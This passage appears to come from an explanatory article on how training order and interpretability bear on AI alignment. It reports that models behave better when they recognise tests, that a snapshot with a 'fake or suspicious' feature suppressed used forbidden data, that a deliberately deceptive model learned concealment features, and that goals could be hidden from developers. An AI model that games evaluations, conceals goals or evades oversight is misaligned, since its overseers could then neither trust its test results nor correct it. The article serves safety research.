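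The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. They had generated the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios and held out the rest. This table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios matched to the documents | Held-out scenarios |
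|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect weak preferences more than a tendency to misbehave. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised the score only to about chance. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence, especially since the held-out scenarios show the same pattern.

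Some of the effect survived *post-training*, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. All four models received the same *supervised fine-tuning*, which trained them to imitate good answers, and the same *direct preference optimisation*, which trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs ended up better than the ordinary one, so post-training doesn't simply preserve what a model learned in earlier training.

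The timing results don't favour early experience. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time. A model that saw about ten times as many such documents, spread throughout training, chose it 13.2% of the time. Before post-training, the late documents had the larger effect. This isn't a clean test of order because the amount of data also differed, but it gives developers little reason to put such material first.

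The study measures behaviour, and nobody tested whether the model that made better choices was any easier to interpret. Its reasons for those choices could be just as hard to find. The scenarios are also much simpler than real work, and each version of the model comes from a single run because the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the runs with other seeds. They have released the models, so others can now compare the internals of networks that differ mainly in the text about AI they were trained on.

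### Proposals for a graded education

Some people have proposed ordering a language model's training texts roughly as schools order a child's reading. A graded curriculum would begin with concrete descriptions of objects and people, then move on to abstract ideas and complicated social situations. Moral examples would also progress from simple acts a child might do to choices adults face. Another version would begin with vetted, factual sources and hold back fantasy until the model had some basis for telling it from reality. A historical curriculum would present literature in chronological order, so that the model met each later idea in the context of what came before.

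Proponents hope that knowledge acquired this way would be better organised and easier to interpret, but they haven't trained models to test these informal ideas. Elgaar and Amiri ran the closest test. They sorted text by the age at which people learn its words and found no new stages in their small models, but they didn't test a curriculum of increasingly complex moral or social situations.

A historical curriculum would be especially hard to evaluate. Very little ancient text survives compared with the modern web, and language, subject matter and moral views all change with the date. If the resulting model were easier to interpret, researchers wouldn't know which of these changes was responsible. The model might also forget much of what it learned from the earliest texts. Finally, a fixed sequence of texts doesn't adapt to what the model already understands, as lessons for a child do.

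### Features tracked through post-training

Post-training already happens in ordered stages, each much shorter than pretraining, so researchers can compare the model before and after each one. Several groups have done this for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still behave badly in use.

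Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed it through four checkpoints of two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights. They found a direction for it from 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator:

v = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")

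They then tested whether this direction separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations. It did so to some extent in the base models, before any post-training. The separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. Supervised fine-tuning also turned the direction by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 degrees in the larger one, but the later stages turned it by less than 4 degrees.

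The researchers also had another language model judge how often the Olmo models' responses showed any sign of knowing about the test:

| Checkpoint | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference optimisation | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After reasoning training | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The internal direction poorly predicted which responses would show such signs. In four of the six models studied, including models from other developers, its best correlation with the judge's scores was lower than that of a random direction. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences. But it did have some causal influence, since pushing a model's activations towards the "evaluator" side made the model mention being tested more often.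 This effect grew at each stage of post-training. A researcher who tracked only the direction would have concluded that little changed after fine-tuning.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar split between what a model represents and how it uses that information. Probes that read activations from a text detected its authorship almost equally well in base and post-trained models. At the position where the model begins its answer, post-training reorganised the information and in some models made it harder to recover. The results of comparing checkpoints can therefore depend on which tokens the researcher examines.

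### What Anthropic learned from an earlier snapshot

Developers have used the same approach on models they were about to release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in September 2025, describes how researchers compared snapshots from different points in training to find sparse autoencoder features that had become more active on *honeypot* prompts, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. One of these features responded to fake or suspicious content. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that a feature related to AI safety also became more active during post-training.

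The researchers then suppressed the "fake or suspicious" feature. In one scenario, a coding task included user data marked "do not use", and the model could score better by training on it. The unmodified model refused to use the data. With the feature suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. So the model's behaviour on tests probably improved during training partly because it increasingly recognised them as tests.

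This doesn't mean the model was hiding bad intentions, because, as Anthropic points out, recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. Even with such features suppressed, the model behaved about as well as Anthropic's previous models, or better. The features also explained only a small part of the variation in its behaviour. Across 1,000 responses to 100 honeypot prompts, they predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

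That last analysis is a good practical reason to keep old snapshots. The researchers wanted to study responses in which the model didn't mention being tested, but the final version produced too few of them, so they used an earlier one. They also used the comparison over training to choose which features to investigate. Once they had the feature, though, they could show its effect by suppressing it in the finished model.

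This kind of monitoring has since become more automatic. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts during that model's post-training and checked them for features related to deception, evaluation awareness, distress and *reward hacking* (earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend).

### Choosing what each example teaches

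Developers could also use interpretability during training to change what a model learns. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this *intentional design*. The aim is to see what a training example would teach the model, then keep only the lessons developers want.

Its main example is text in which a model solves maths problems while talking like a pirate. Training on this text makes the model better at maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. To separate these lessons, the company compares the gradient with the features in a sparse autoencoder. If f_i is how active feature i is at some token, d_i is its direction, and g is the gradient with respect to the activations, then the score for that feature is

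score_i = average over tokens of f_i·(d_i·g)

A large positive or negative score suggests that the example would change the feature's role. An algorithm, or another language model following written principles, could then block the pirate lesson but keep the maths.

Simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model learns another way to represent the same thing. Goodfire says it has methods that avoid this, and describes one for reducing false statements. A probe running on a frozen copy of the model detects false statements and supplies the reward, and Goodfire reports that the probe still works on the model after training. The company presents these as early results, and most of the proposal concerns methods that don't exist yet.

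The company acknowledges two serious difficulties. The meaning of a feature can change during training, so its label may go out of date. And if developers use their interpretability tools to train a model, they can no longer rely on the same tools to test it independently. The suggested answer is to train with one set of tools and test with another, but most current tools share assumptions about how networks represent things, so if training causes one tool to misread the model, others might misread it too.

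Intentional design differs from a curriculum because it could leave the order of the data unchanged. If it succeeded, that would support the sceptic who thinks developers should shape structure directly. But it would require understanding the network throughout training, which developmental researchers also want.

### Catching a goal before the model can hide it

The safety argument for early observation starts with a model that has an unwanted goal and understands that its developers would remove the goal if they found it. The model could behave well throughout training and testing. It might also avoid thinking about the goal, or plan to behave well until something very unusual happens. Interpretability tools that work on other models could then fail, and developers couldn't tell from a clean result whether the model was safe or good at hiding its goal.

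Earlier in training, the model may have had the goal but not yet been able to conceal it. Developers who checked throughout training could catch the goal then, while their tools still worked. They could also look for something a deceptive model would need first, such as long-term planning, and try to prevent it from developing.

This works only if the goal forms before the ability to hide it, and language models may develop the two in the opposite order. Heidari and colleagues found that base models already distinguish tests from ordinary use to some extent, before post-training teaches them to act as assistants. Pretraining text also contains many stories about AIs that deceive people. If a model acquires its lasting goals mainly in post-training, it may have learned a good deal about concealment by then. However, a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use without exploiting the difference,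 and the growing effect of steering suggests that the base models made less use of it.

An experiment on a model deliberately made deceptive gives a more hopeful example. *When are concealment features learned* traced 43 features that separate the model's concealing responses from its confessions. The features associated with deflecting questions appeared only after adversarial training, in which the model learned to resist attempts to expose it. After the earlier stage, which trained it to exploit flaws in its reward, the model therefore had the unwanted behaviour without these signs of concealment. But the model's builders chose the order of its training stages, so the result doesn't show whether the unwanted behaviour or the concealment would come first in an ordinary model.

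Developers would also have to recognise the goal in an early and perhaps very crude form. Explaining one feature is much easier than showing that an unwanted goal is absent from the whole network. There may be no clear moment when the goal appears. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) trained tiny transformers on sequences generated by a process with three hidden states. Probes showed the networks' internal estimates of those states improving smoothly over 10 million training steps. In a run ten times longer, the estimates later moved away from the mathematical ideal and began to level off. If goals develop in the same way, any threshold for raising an alarm would be somewhat arbitrary.

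The value of an early warning also depends on path dependence. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers two possibilities, one of which is that different training runs mostly end in similar models. In that case, developers would learn little about the finished model from early checks.

Even when developers correctly detect that a model is forming an unwanted goal, they face a difficult choice about how to respond. If they train the model until their tools no longer detect the goal, they may teach it to represent the goal in a way the tools miss. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the data seems safer, provided they understand what caused the goal to form.

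Early checks still provide an extra chance to find a problem, and they require few extra resources if the checkpoints already exist. But passing them would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Why large models are hard to test

Researchers outside the big developers can follow only a few families of models through pretraining, because most developers don't publish intermediate checkpoints. The largest model in Liu and colleagues' study had 13 billion weights. Developers can analyze their own checkpoints, but outsiders usually can't repeat the analysis.

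Changing the order of pretraining also takes a lot of computing. Each run in Tice and colleagues' study took about 20,000 processor-hours on H100 data-centre chips. The fair test described earlier needs about 31 pairs of networks to detect a medium-sized effect. At this scale, those 62 runs would take about 1.24 million processor-hours, not counting the work of interpreting the results. Changing the order of post-training would take far less computing, because every version could start from the same base model, but it wouldn't show the effect of early pretraining.

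Language models learn many things at once, and more money wouldn't solve that problem. If the 91 tasks in Liu and colleagues' study were spread evenly over 20 checkpoints, four or five would emerge at each one, along with many skills that nobody was measuring. A maze designer can leave out diamonds until an agent has learned about colour, but a language model learns grammar, facts and style together from nearly every page of text. Even the short pirate text taught the model to use encouraging language and to begin phrases with "So".
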